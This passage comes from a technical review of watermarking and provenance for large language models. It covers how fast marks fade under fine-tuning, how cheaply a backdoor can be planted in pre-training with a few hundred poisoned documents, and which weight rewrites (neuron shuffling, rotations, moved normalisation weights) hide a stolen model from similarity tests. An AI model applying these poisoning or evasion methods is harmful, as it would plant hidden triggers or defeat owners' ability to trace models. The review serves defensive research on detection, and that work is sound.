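After 2,500 training steps on web text, the long version's detection rate was already below the short version's rate after 500 steps. Longer embedding therefore raised the number of tokens needed for removal less than fivefold, from 8.2 million to under 41 million, even though it used 60 to 225 times as many tokens to embed the watermark. The range depends on which figure for the short version's embedding tokens is right.

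If removal tokens grew as a power of embedding tokens, the exponent would be at most 0.3 to 0.4. Suppose an owner embedded the mark throughout training, so that embedding tokens grew in proportion to training tokens. With an exponent of 0.4, ten times as many training tokens would raise removal tokens 2.5-fold, and the ratio of removal tokens to training tokens would fall to a quarter of its previous value.

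Even this is too optimistic, because the gain levelled off. A copy with 20,000 steps of embedding, or roughly 1.2 to 1.4 billion tokens, kept its watermark better than one with 2,500 steps. It also did better than copies with more than 20,000 steps, by up to ten percentage points at a stricter false-alarm rate. Beyond 80,000 steps, more embedding made almost no difference. One plausible reason is that the copy imitates a watermark of fixed strength, so it has little left to learn once it matches that strength.

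Training from random weights helped most against fine-tuning on maths. Gloaguen's team suggests that the model trained this way kept its watermark on other subjects because it had never learned from unmarked text. This would help when customers specialise a model, but someone trying to remove the watermark can fine-tune on web text instead.

The method also requires the owner to train twice, because it needs an already trained, unmarked model to imitate. If both models have *N* parameters and train on *D* tokens, the first run takes 6*ND* operations and the second takes 8*ND*, including those used to compute the first model's predictions. The total is about 2.3 times the operations needed for normal training.

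*OpenMarkX* (2025) reports a mark for Llama 3 8B that fades more slowly than the distilled green list. After 300 steps of fine-tuning on the Alpaca instructions, the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate was 54.3%, a relative improvement of 2.8%. After 1,500 steps, the improvement had grown to 16.5%, but the detection rate had fallen to 16.9%.

### Planting a trigger mark during pre-training

An owner can add a trigger mark during pre-training at almost no cost. The evidence comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker adds documents to the training text to plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens per weight, and also used half and double that amount for the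 two smallest sizes.

Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. This was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were too few. The 250 documents totaled 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

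The cost of planting a backdoor therefore hardly depends on model size. The same experiment also provides some evidence about how models forget backdoors. The 13B model trained on an average of about a billion tokens of clean text between poisoned documents, compared with 48 million for the 600M model. If clean text had erased the backdoor equally fast in both, the larger model should have needed more poisoned documents, unless it learned more from each one. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models do learn from fewer examples. It is also possible that clean pre-training erases very little at any model size.

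To measure persistence directly, they planted a different backdoor in Pythia 6.9B, an open model, that made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. The backdoor faded only slowly when they continued pre-training the model on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. That is 1.2% of the model's full training, about 3,000 times the share that hid most of the green-list mark in Llama 2 7B.

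How slowly the backdoors faded depended on how the team had mixed the poisoned examples into the training. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. In a separate run, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. With such a decline, if the rate falls ten points between steps 100 and 1,000, it takes until step 10,000 to fall another ten.

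Clean fine-tuning was more effective. Souly's team planted a backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B at the start of fine-tuning, then continued fine-tuning on harmless examples. After 100,000 harmless examples, the backdoor almost never worked, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. If the harmless examples averaged 500 tokens and Meta trained this model on 15 trillion tokens, as it did Llama 3 70B, removal took 50 million tokens, or about 3 millionths of the number used in training.

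Fine-tuning aimed at the response was even faster. In Pythia, fine-tuning on 2,000 German questions with English answers nearly eliminated the switch to German. The attacker has to know the hidden response but not the trigger. Owners can keep their preset answers secret, but not if they use a published design in which the answer is always the same.

None of these persistence tests compared models of different sizes. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) found that backdoors planted after pre-training survived safety training more often in larger models. This result suggests that *a* is above 0 for this kind of response, but it doesn't show by how much.

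### A proof that assumes the attacker has no text

Christ and colleagues have a theorem that seems to offer owners much more. It concerns their random offsets in the output layer, one for each of the *n* tokens in the vocabulary, with a standard deviation of *σ*. Taken together, the offsets are a change of length about *σ*√*n*, where length means the square root of the sum of squares. The theorem states that anyone who removes the mark from the offsets almost certainly ends up at a distance from the original model of at least about

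*σn* / √(log *n*)

This is √(*n* / log *n*) times as long as the change that added the mark. For Llama 2, whose vocabulary size *n* is 32,000 tokens, the factor is about 46, ignoring constants.

Removing the watermark means moving the model back along one of *n* directions, and the proof relies on the attacker not knowing which. A step in a random direction covers only about 1/√*n* of its length along the right one, so undoing a change of length *σ*√*n* takes a step of about *σn*. (The logarithm comes from making the chance of a lucky guess negligible.) Most of that step is in irrelevant directions, and distance from the original model is the proof's measure of lost quality.

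Christ and colleagues model this ignorance by assuming that, to the attacker, the original offsets are normally distributed around the marked ones, with every direction equally likely. Such an attacker can do little better than add random noise. The team tested this attack on OPT 6.7B, an open model from Meta. When *σ* was at least 0.6, noise as large as the offsets left detection above 80%, and noise five times as large reduced text quality to nearly zero.

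Fresh text breaks this assumption because it contains information about the right direction. The theorem has to exclude an attacker who knows enough to train a new model, but one who knows far less can still know something useful. In the 8.2 million tokens of web text used for the 500-step runs, a token that makes up one in 10,000 appears about 820 times, enough to estimate its frequency to within about 3.5%. Gloaguen and colleagues used offsets with a *σ* of 0.6, and an offset of that size changes a token's odds by a factor of 1.8. The marked model's errors are therefore easy to detect from the text, and training corrects them.

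That explains how 500 steps of full fine-tuning could lower the detection rate from 0.98 to 0.24. The offsets can hardly have moved. The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, limits the average change at each step to about the learning rate, and the learning rates over those 500 steps add up to 0.0025. That is less than half a per cent of a typical offset, so the other layers must have changed to compensate.

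The proof for detection in text doesn't cover this, because it considers only attackers who change the offsets. Christ's team argues that an attacker who removed the watermark by changing other weights could use the result to find equivalent changes to the offsets, but leaves a formal proof to future work. An owner who obtained the fine-tuned weights would probably still find the offsets almost intact, unless the attacker had disabled the component that holds them.

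The text guarantee is also weak for short passages. At a *σ* of 0.3, it is meaningful only for passages with at least about 125 distinct tokens, but most of the team's samples of around 300 tokens had fewer than 100 distinct tokens.

Even for an attacker with no text, the theorem doesn't link removal to the cost of training, because the factor depends on the size of the vocabulary. Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens would raise the factor 1.9 times, from 46 to 87, while Meta raised the number of training tokens 7.5 times. The factor also measures distance, not computation, and a large change to the offsets takes no more arithmetic than a small one.

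### Guarantees against attackers with little computation

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, limit the attacker's computation instead, which is closer to what a cost ratio measures. In their definition of a watermark for classification tasks, the owner gives the attacker an accurate classifier and a set of test inputs. The owner can recognise a stolen classifier by its errors on those inputs, because an attacker below a stated computing limit can't avoid making many, while someone who trained a separate classifier can answer with few.

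The attacker must also be unable to tell the test inputs from ordinary ones. The prompts in *Instructional Fingerprinting* would not meet this condition because they contain jumbled characters.

Głuch and colleagues prove in their main theorem that every learning task allows at least one of three things: a watermark of this kind, a defence that detects inputs designed to cause errors, or a set of inputs that look ordinary but fool every classifier trained with similar resources. The theorem doesn't guarantee a watermark for any particular task. Where a watermark does exist, the guarantee covers only attackers with fewer than about √*S* / log *S* operations, where *S* is the number of elementary operations needed to learn the task.

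That limit is tiny for a language model. Training Llama 2 7B took about 8.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Ignoring constants, that would put the limit at about 4 billion operations, fewer than the 14 billion the model needs to process one token. The theorem is about classifiers, so this only illustrates the scale, but any realistic attacker would exceed such a limit.

The limit also grows more slowly than the training cost. If *S* rises a hundredfold, the limit rises a little less than tenfold, so its share of the training cost falls to about a tenth. The cost ratio falls at almost the same rate when *a* is 0, so as models grow, the guarantee is no stronger than in that case.

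Głuch's team also constructed a family of tasks with a better guarantee. Let *d* be the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the possible classifiers are, and *ε* the error rate the owner accepts. The owner needs about *d*/*ε* operations, and the mark is safe against attackers who use up to *d*/100. The attacker's limit is then about *ε*/100 of the owner's operations, however large *d* is. At a 1% error rate, that fraction is one ten-thousandth.

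So in principle, removing a watermark can require a constant share of the training compute as tasks become more complex. But these tasks were built to have that property, and an attacker with *d*/100 operations can't read enough examples to learn one of them. Known watermarks for language models fall short of this guarantee. The text watermarks in Llama 2 7B mostly faded with about 1/250,000 of the training compute. The guaranteed share is proportional to *ε*, so it would also shrink if larger models made fewer errors.

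### Marks with a certified radius

A certified mark comes with a proof that it survives every change to the weights up to a stated distance, called the radius, whatever the attacker knows. Bansal, Chiang and colleagues certified trigger marks in ResNet-18, a small image classifier, in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (2022).

To test a suspect classifier, the owner adds random noise to all its weights and counts how many trigger images still get their preset labels. The owner repeats this many times and takes the median. If the attacker has moved the weights only a short distance compared with the noise, the results can't have changed much. Let *σ* now be the standard deviation of the noise on each weight. After any change shorter than *r*, the median is at least as high as the level that the original marked classifier exceeds with probability

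Φ(*r* / *σ*)

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. For *r* equal to *σ*, this is the level that 84% of noisy copies of the original exceed.

Bansal's team made the mark withstand the noise by adding noise to the weights while training on the trigger images. This roughly doubled the training time and lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.3% to 86.0%. When the trigger images were photographs with text added, the proof guaranteed that all the trigger labels would survive a change to the weights of up to 0.6. The guarantee fell to 51% of the labels for a change of 1 and to 5% for a change of 1.2.

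Ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights much further than that. One epoch moved them by 2.85 at a learning rate of 0.0001 and by 19.93 at 0.001. If the weights moved at a steady pace, an attacker would leave a radius of 1 after about a third of an epoch at the lower rate and a twentieth at the higher one. The owner had trained for 100 epochs on the same number of images, so the proof guarantees only that removal takes at least about 0.35% of the training compute at the lower rate, or 0.05% at the higher one.

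A better proof couldn't extend the radius much. Bansal and colleagues searched for the most damaging change at each distance and found one of length 1.8 that cut accuracy to 8.4%, worse than guessing among ten classes. No useful mark can survive every change of that length, because some of them destroy the classifier. Yet even one epoch of gentle fine-tuning moves the model farther than that while doing little harm.

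In practice, the mark often lasted much longer than the proof guaranteed. On CIFAR-10, the noisy test still found every trigger label after 50 epochs of fine-tuning, half the number used in the original training. But that test requires the suspect model's weights, and when the team tested the outputs without noise, only about 10% of the labels remained. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning at the higher learning rate erased the mark completely. On CIFAR-10, the noisy test found no trigger labels after an attack that penalised large weights, though 27% still appeared in the outputs without noise.

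Larger models make certification harder. The radius is a multiple of *σ* and does not automatically grow with the number of weights. But with a typical optimiser, a training step can change every weight by up to about the learning rate, so the longest possible step grows with the square root of the number of weights. The radius would have to grow at the same rate to guarantee that the watermark survives the same number of steps.

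Shekhar and colleagues derived a guarantee for OpenStamp that limits changes to the token scores instead of the weights. If *g* is the gap between the largest and smallest changes that fine-tuning makes to any token's score, the average evidence per token can change by at most

tanh(*g*/4) × the same gap for the changes made by the mark

For their LoRA run on Llama 2 7B, *g* averaged 10.4, and tanh(2.6) is 0.99. The formula therefore allows a loss almost as large as the watermark's whole gap, enough to wipe out all the evidence. The formula also doesn't give how many training tokens an attacker needs to reach a given *g*.

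### Keeping pace with training

No published method has been shown to make the number of tokens needed for removal rise in proportion to training tokens. The best candidate is probably a trigger mark spread through pre-training, since it is so easy to plant and clean pre-training erased the Pythia backdoor so slowly. Researchers could plant one in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, as Souly's team did with its backdoors, and count the fine-tuning tokens needed to erase it at each size. This would measure *a* over a 22-fold range of sizes.

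Even if *a* were 1, the ratio would only stay at its starting value, which for many marks is a few millionths. To make theft pointless, an owner would also have to raise that value by a factor of several hundred thousand.

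## How far fine-tuning moves a model's weights

Removing a watermark with a few million tokens of training leaves the weights very close to the stolen ones, because training adjusts weights in small steps and a short run at a low learning rate takes too few steps to move them far. An owner who can no longer detect the mark may therefore still recognise the weights. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) and *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compare weights to test whether models share an ancestor. How well this can work depends first on how far the weights move.

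### Two measures of drift

Let *w* be the list of all the weights before training and *w*′ the list afterwards. The length of a list, written ‖*w*‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Then

relative distance = ‖*w*′ − *w*‖ / ‖*w*‖

cosine similarity = (*w* · *w*′) / (‖*w*‖ ‖*w*′‖)

where *w* · *w*′ means multiplying each old weight by the matching new one and adding up the results.

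A model with only two weights, 3 and 4, has a weight vector of length 5. If fine-tuning changes the weights to 2.6 and 4.3, the change is (−0.4, 0.3), which has length 0.5, so the relative distance is 10%. The new vector's length is about 5.025, and the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is (3 × 2.6 + 4 × 4.3) / (5 × 5.025), or about 0.995.

Cosine similarity barely changes when the weights change slightly. The change in this example is at right angles to the original weights, as almost any random change to billions of weights would be. For a change like this, a relative distance of *d* gives a cosine similarity of 1/√(1 + *d*²), which is 0.99995 for a distance of 1%. Cosine similarity also doesn't depend on the overall size of the weights, so doubling every weight leaves it at 1 while the relative distance is 100%. Two separately trained models with weights of similar size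 should have a cosine similarity near 0 and a relative distance near 141%.

### A bound from the learning rate

Most developers train language models with Adam or a close variant of it. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. The size of the step therefore depends on the learning rate, *η*, and hardly at all on how large the gradients are. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, prove that no step can exceed

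*η* √[(1 − β<sub>1</sub>) / (1 − β<sub>2</sub>)]

where β<sub>1</sub> and β<sub>2</sub> set how slowly the two averages forget. That is 10*η* with common default settings and 1.41*η* with those used for Llama and Qwen models. Getting anywhere near 10*η* takes a long spell of almost no gradient followed by a sudden burst, and the effect soon fades. In ordinary training the step is about *η*.

After *T* steps at a constant learning rate *η*, each weight has moved by at most about *ηT*. For 500 steps at a rate of 0.00001, this bound is 0.005. Miahi and Belilovsky measured five language models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights and found an average weight size between 0.012 and 0.022, so the bound is 23% to 40% of an average weight. The relative distance also can't exceed that percentage, however many weights the model has.

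A weight would move that far only if every step pushed it in the same direction. If the steps go up or down at random, they mostly cancel, and the weight typically moves by about *η*√*T*. For the same 500 steps, this is 0.00022, or 1% to 2% of an average weight.

One measured run suggests that the random estimate is more realistic than the bound. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports a change of length 10.4 across the attention and feed-forward layers of Qwen2.5 0.5B after 1,840 steps. Those layers hold about 358 million weights, so the typical weight moved by 0.00055. The learning rate peaked at 0.00002 and then declined. With those settings, the bound allows a movement of about 0.018, over 30 times the measured value, while the random estimate gives 0.00053. The random estimate is so close to the measured value that the match must be partly luck. The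 relative distance is about 3%.

Neither formula includes the movement from weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, but at a common setting of 0.1 this adds only 0.05% over 500 steps. The formulas' limit applies only to optimisers that rescale the gradient. With LoRA, the steps update two small matrices and the model's weights change by their product, so neither formula applies directly.

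The 500 steps on web text that hid most of the green-list mark in Llama 2 7B used lower learning rates on average. The bound for that run is 0.0025, and the random estimate is 0.00013. The random estimate is about 1% of an average weight if Llama 2's weights are of ordinary size. These figures are calculated, and a limited search found no measurement of drift in a language model whose mark had just been removed.

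### The distance to an unmarked network

Gan, Li and colleagues (2023) measured this directly in an image classifier in *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability*. They fine-tuned a watermarked network until it mostly stopped giving the trigger images their preset label. Its weights had moved by a relative distance of 14%, and it was still accurate on ordinary images. They also moved the weights in a direction chosen to weaken the watermark, and found accurate networks with almost no watermark left within a relative distance of 3%.

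An attacker can't simply follow that direction, because finding it requires the owner's trigger images. Fine-tuning takes a longer path. The team's standard fine-tuning attack made 30 passes over a fifth of the data, while the original training made 100 passes over the other four fifths, so the attack used 7.5% as much compute. It started at a learning rate of 0.05, with an optimiser that lacks Adam's limit on step size.

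The 14% figure is therefore a poor guide to language models, where fine-tuning uses far smaller steps. The gap between 14% and 3% is more informative because it shows that distance alone doesn't determine whether a watermark survives. Similarly, Shekhar and colleagues found that the direction of a change to the token scores mattered more than its size.

### Drift by type of training

Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured how far the weights of several open models moved at each stage of training. These stages include supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to favour the better of two answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) covers two larger models and compares reinforcement learning through LoRA with full-parameter reinforcement learning.

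| Training | Model | Relative distance | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with LoRA, 100 steps | 32B | 0.015–0.017% | *What Broke & Why* |
| DPO | 1B to 8B | 0.01–0.1% | Shiromani |
| Reinforcement learning | Olmo 3 7B | 0.06–0.15% | Shiromani |
| Reinforcement learning, 200 steps | 14B | 0.11% | *What Broke & Why* |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 1,840 steps | Qwen2.5 0.5B | about 3% | Calculated from *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* |
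| Supervised fine-tuning | Olmo 3 7B | 15–16% | Shiromani |
| Stretches of pre-training | Olmo 3 7B | 37–38% | Shiromani |

The LoRA run moved the weights about a seventh as far as the full run. It also used a different model and half as many steps, so LoRA may not explain the whole difference. LoRA left the token embeddings and the output layer unchanged. The table has no figure for LoRA on ordinary text, the kind of training researchers have used against watermarks.

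Reinforcement learning changes many weights so little that they appear not to change. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning and found 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged. The share was 86% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero after more than 8,000 steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

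Their test counted two weights as equal if they differed by less than 0.00001, which is too coarse for small weights. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a test that adjusts to the size of each weight. On a newer set of models, 36% to 92% of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

Much of this lack of change comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in a 16-bit format that loses any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.01, that limit is about 0.00004. At a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical for reinforcement learning, it takes about 13 steps in the same direction to add up to a change that large. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the stored weights stayed the same from one step to the next, although nearly all had a nonzero gradient.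 When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent lack of change disappeared.

Training software normally keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which small changes add up. Without that copy, small changes are lost. Shiromani trained Qwen2.5 0.5B without the copy, and 99% of its weights never changed at a learning rate of 0.0000005. At a rate 100 times higher, 36% to 46% never changed.

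As reinforcement learning continues, each step adds less to the distance the weights have moved. *PRISM* (2026) followed two models for 960 steps and found that most of the movement came in the first 200 to 400. By step 400, the attention layers of one model had covered 80% of their final distance, somewhat more than the 65% that random steps at a constant rate would give.

**Supervised fine-tuning** moves weights much further, by about 3% in the small Qwen model and 15–16% in Olmo. Differences in run length and learning rate could easily explain the gap. By the random estimate, a model with weights the size of Qwen2.5 7B's moves 15% in about 2,200 steps at a learning rate of 0.00005.

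Older models fall in or near the same range. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu et al., 2023) found that supervised fine-tuning usually changed weights by less than 0.002. 80% of the weights moved by less than 0.0006 in WizardMath 13B, a maths model built on Llama 2, and by less than 0.0016 in WizardLM 13B, which follows general instructions. If Llama 2's weights are of ordinary size, the relative distances are roughly 2–3% for WizardMath and 5–8% for WizardLM.

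**Continued pre-training** moves the weights much further. Shiromani studied stretches of pre-training from 30,000 to a million steps long, which would be 120 billion to 4 trillion tokens at a plausible batch size of four million tokens. Even a distance of 38% leaves a cosine similarity of about 0.93 with the original weights if the change is at right angles to them.

Yu and colleagues report a larger change for Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens, mostly code. Many weights in a model fine-tuned from the 13B version differed from Llama 2's by around 0.03, which is more than the size of an average weight. Two unrelated models would differ by about that much. Either this training moved the weights far more than Olmo's did, or something besides training contributed, such as the weights being stored in a different order in the two releases.

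These distances are a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour changed. Shiromani compared the effect of each weight change on the model's predictions with the effect of a random change of the same length. On a mixture of web, chat, maths and code text, stretches of pre-training had about the same effect as random changes. Supervised fine-tuning had about 5 times the effect, reinforcement learning 400 to 1,500 times, and DPO 400 to 23,000 times. A model can therefore behave quite differently, and might well lose a watermark, after its weights move by less than a thousandth of their length.

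### Do larger models move less?

The random estimate of relative distance is *η*√*T* divided by the typical weight size, so the number of weights can affect it only through *η*, *T* or the typical weight size. Typical weight size shows no steady trend in Qwen2.5, averaging 0.0145, 0.0218 and 0.0124 at 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion weights. But developers usually train larger models at lower learning rates, and halving the rate halves the drift.

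The number of steps depends on how many tokens removal takes. If larger models need the same number of tokens (*a* = 0) and the attacker keeps the same batch size and learning rate, drift stays the same. If *a* = 1, a model ten times larger needs ten times as many steps but drifts only about 3.2 times as far.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in the 8B version of Tülu 3, an open model, and 95.2% in the 70B version. Larger models may move less, but a lower learning rate could also explain the difference, because it would leave more changes below the rounding threshold. We can't tell from these counts alone which explanation is right.

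The distances also leave it unclear whether larger models drift less. Full reinforcement learning moved the 14B model in *What Broke & Why* by 0.11%, within the 0.06% to 0.15% that Shiromani found for Olmo 3 7B. The larger model shows no sign of smaller drift, but it is only about twice the size of the other, and their training recipes differed.

Yu and colleagues also deleted 99% of the fine-tuning changes at random and scaled up the rest. WizardMath 70B still worked well, while the 7B and 13B versions failed. This shows that the larger model's changes were more redundant, but not that they were smaller.

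Shiromani used the same learning rates for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion weights, which removes the main confounder. At the same relative distance, the effect of supervised fine-tuning, again measured against that of random changes, was 4 to 6 times as large in the larger model. Larger models may therefore need less drift to change their behaviour, but the result could also arise because random changes have less effect in a larger model.

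Extending such matched runs to models with 70 billion weights, and recording how far each model moves, would separate the effect of model size from that of learning rate. The figures for models with more than 32 billion weights, Tülu 3 70B and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, count the weights that didn't change and don't measure how far the others moved.

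## Tracing a model's origin from its weights

A short run of fine-tuning changes a model's weights so little that an owner who obtains a suspect model's weights can test whether they descend from the original without a watermark. Training starts from random weights, and no other developer will draw the same ones. Tong et al. found in *SeedPrints* that these starting weights leave a lasting, identifying trace in the model, which their test can detect from the first moments of training through later fine-tuning.

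*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines two models as independent if they began from separately drawn random weights, even if they trained on the same data or one learned to imitate the other. Lineage detection therefore tests for inherited weights rather than copied behaviour.

To run a test, the owner obtains both sets of weights, lines up the matching parts and computes their similarity. To find the false-alarm rate, the owner then compares that similarity with the similarities between models that different teams trained separately. This step is often the weakest. If the suspect model scores higher than all *n* unrelated models, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1/(*n* + 1), and a larger gap in the scores does not lower that limit. Thakur and Khoury found seven unrelated models with the same shape as Llama 2 7B, so the limit for their comparison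 is one in eight.

False alarms matter most to an owner who screens many models. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (Wu, Zhao and Wang, 2025) reports that Hugging Face and similar sites host over a million models. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate could wrongly flag 10,000 of them. The paper's method, which records how a model's gradients respond to random noise, sorted 58 models into five families with 94% accuracy. That is accurate enough to help catalogue models, but not to accuse anyone.

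### Rewrites that change the weights and nothing else

The simplest measure of similarity is the cosine similarity between the two models' weights. It works well on models that nobody has disguised. Thakur and Khoury compared 45 pairs of small GPT-2-style models and found that every descendant scored higher than every unrelated model.

However, the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Take a tiny network with one input *x* and two hidden neurons, whose output is

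1 × *f*(2*x*) + 3 × *f*(−*x*)

Listing the second neuron first gives the same function, but the list of weights changes from (2, −1, 1, 3) to (−1, 2, 3, 1). The cosine similarity between the two lists is only 0.13.

Shuffling a model's neurons is a function-preserving rewrite: it changes the weights but not the outputs. When Thakur and Khoury did this to fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, direct cosine similarity lost more than 93% of its signal each time. An attacker can also double the weights going into some neurons and halve the weights coming out, or rotate the coordinates the whole model uses to represent tokens.

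These changes take almost no compute. Shuffling takes no arithmetic, and rescaling takes about one multiplication per weight. Rotation takes the most, but for Llama 2 7B it needs about as much arithmetic as processing 4,096 tokens. That is less than a billionth of the training compute, or under a second on an H800 at the speed assumed earlier.

### Quantities that rewrites leave alone

One answer is to compare combinations of weights in which the rewrite cancels out. HuRef, a method from 2024, multiplies several matrices together:

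*E W*<sub>Q</sub><sup>T</sup> *W*<sub>K</sub> *E*<sup>T</sup>

*E* is a table with a row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The query and key matrices, *W*<sub>Q</sub> and *W*<sub>K</sub>, determine how much attention one token pays to another. If an attacker rotates the model's coordinates with a matrix *R*, these three matrices become *ER*, *W*<sub>Q</sub>*R* and *W*<sub>K</sub>*R*. The product *E* *W*<sub>Q</sub><sup>T</sup> *W*<sub>K</sub> *E*<sup>T</sup> stays the same, because each *R* in it is multiplied by its transpose and *RR*<sup>T</sup> is the identity matrix. HuRef uses two more products of this kind and compares all three by cosine similarity.

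Zhu and colleagues found a way to rewrite a model's weights that defeats HuRef. Before each attention layer, a normalisation step multiplies every coordinate by a learned weight, and HuRef's formula omits those weights. An attacker can change them along with the rotation and adjust the neighbouring matrices to compensate. A copy of Llama 2 7B rewritten in this way gave the same outputs as the original, but its HuRef similarity to the original was only 0.08 to 0.10, within the range of −0.01 to 0.13 for unrelated models. Ordinary fine-tuned versions scored at least 0.98. The algebra suggests that including the normalisation weights in HuRef's product would make this rewrite cancel out too.

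Thakur and Khoury use a different product, which they call a centred residual signature. For each feed-forward layer, they multiply the matrix that leads out of the hidden neurons by the one that leads in, and then remove the part that lies along the identity matrix *I*:

*M* = *W*<sub>out</sub> *W*<sub>in</sub>

*C* = *M* − (tr(*M*) / *d*) *I*

Here tr(*M*) is the sum of *M*'s diagonal entries and *d* is the width of the model. Shuffling the neurons reorders the columns of *W*<sub>out</sub> and the rows of *W*<sub>in</sub> in the same way, so *M* stays the same. The method removes the identity part because all trained networks of this type develop one, which makes unrelated models look slightly alike. Removing it reduced the average similarity between independent GPT-2-style models from 0.027 to 0.0015. The final score is the cosine similarity between the two models' *C* matrices, averaged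 across layers.

Compared with Llama 2 7B, Meta's chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna, another fine-tuned model, scored 0.996. Code Llama, which was trained on another 500 billion tokens, scored 0.336, and the seven unrelated models scored below 0.0005. Shuffling did not change the scores.

Thakur and Khoury acknowledge that a rotation would destroy the similarity, but they argue that nobody can rotate a model with learned normalisation weights without changing its outputs. However, the rewrite by Zhu and colleagues does this for Llama models by moving those weights into the neighbouring matrices. An attacker could therefore probably hide a Llama model from this test for less than a billionth of its training cost.

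Another option is to use a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its input along each of its main directions. Rotating the matrix from either side doesn't change them. *Ghost in the Transformer*, by Wang, Ma and colleagues, multiplies attention matrices to get products that are already invariant to some rewrites, then computes the singular values of those products.

### Matching neurons one by one

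Zhu and colleagues get much stronger evidence from the order of the neurons. Training treats all the hidden neurons in a layer alike, so it is exactly as likely to produce a model with those neurons shuffled as the original. If the suspect is independent, its neurons should resemble those of the original no better than those of a shuffled copy. The owner can make as many shuffled copies as needed, so they don't have to find other models for comparison.

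A shortcut avoids making the copies at all. For each layer, the test pairs every neuron in one model with a neuron in the other so that the total similarity is as high as possible. It then checks whether the pairing follows the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation:

*r* = 1 − 6 Σ *d*<sub>i</sub>² / [*h*(*h*² − 1)]

where *h* is the number of neurons and *d*<sub>i</sub> is how far apart neuron *i* and its partner are in the two lists. If five neurons pair up in order, *r* is 1. If they pair with neurons 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4, *r* is 0.3, which could easily happen by chance with so few. But each feed-forward layer in Llama 2 7B has 11,008 neurons, and an *r* of just 0.05 would then have a probability below one in ten million if the models were independent. Combining all 32 layers makes the evidence stronger still.

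The team applied this test to all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. For all 69 related pairs, the p-value (the probability of a match at least this good between independent models) was below 10<sup>−307</sup>, too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models, the maths model Llemma, had 750 billion tokens of further training after Llama 2. That is 37.5% of the number of tokens used to train Llama 2, and about 90,000 times the 8.2 million tokens that hid most of the green-list mark.

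Code Llama also matched Llama 2 in this test, which relies on both models listing their neurons in the same order. So a different neuron order can't explain why Code Llama's weights are so far from Llama 2's, at least in the feed-forward layers of the 7B version.

To check for false alarms, the team trained two OLMo models on the same data, with different starting weights and a different order of examples. They ran four tests at four points in training, and the lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is unremarkable for that many results. Comparing models' outputs was less reliable. Two unrelated models made predictions closer to Llama 2's than Code Llama did, even though Code Llama was derived from Llama 2.

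A thief can defeat the order-based test by shuffling the neurons after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues have a second version that handles this, using the two sets of incoming weights that each hidden neuron has in these models. It pairs up the neurons once by the signals from the first set and once by those from the second, then checks whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling changes both pairings in the same way, so it doesn't affect whether they agree. This version's false-alarm rate is unproven, but its values for the 141 independent pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values should be. It also identified the rotated copies that HuRef failed to identify.

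In a harder trial, the team replaced one feed-forward layer at a time with a new one twice as wide, trained from random weights to reproduce the old layer's outputs. The test still identified all 32 replacements, apparently because each new layer had to learn much the same neurons to produce the same outputs. Nobody replaced all the layers at once, so it is unclear how well the test would work on a model that someone has mostly rebuilt.

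Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, start instead from the token table. They look for the reordering and sign changes that best line up the columns of the two models' tables, and apply them to the query and key matrices. Then they compare the matrices using centred kernel alignment. Apart from some statistical corrections, this is the cosine similarity between *XX*<sup>T</sup> and *YY*<sup>T</sup>, where *X* and *Y* are the aligned matrices. Rotating the columns of *X* gives *XU*, where *U* is a rotation matrix, and (*XU*)(*XU*)<sup>T</sup> equals *XX*<sup>T</sup>, so these rotations don't change the similarity.

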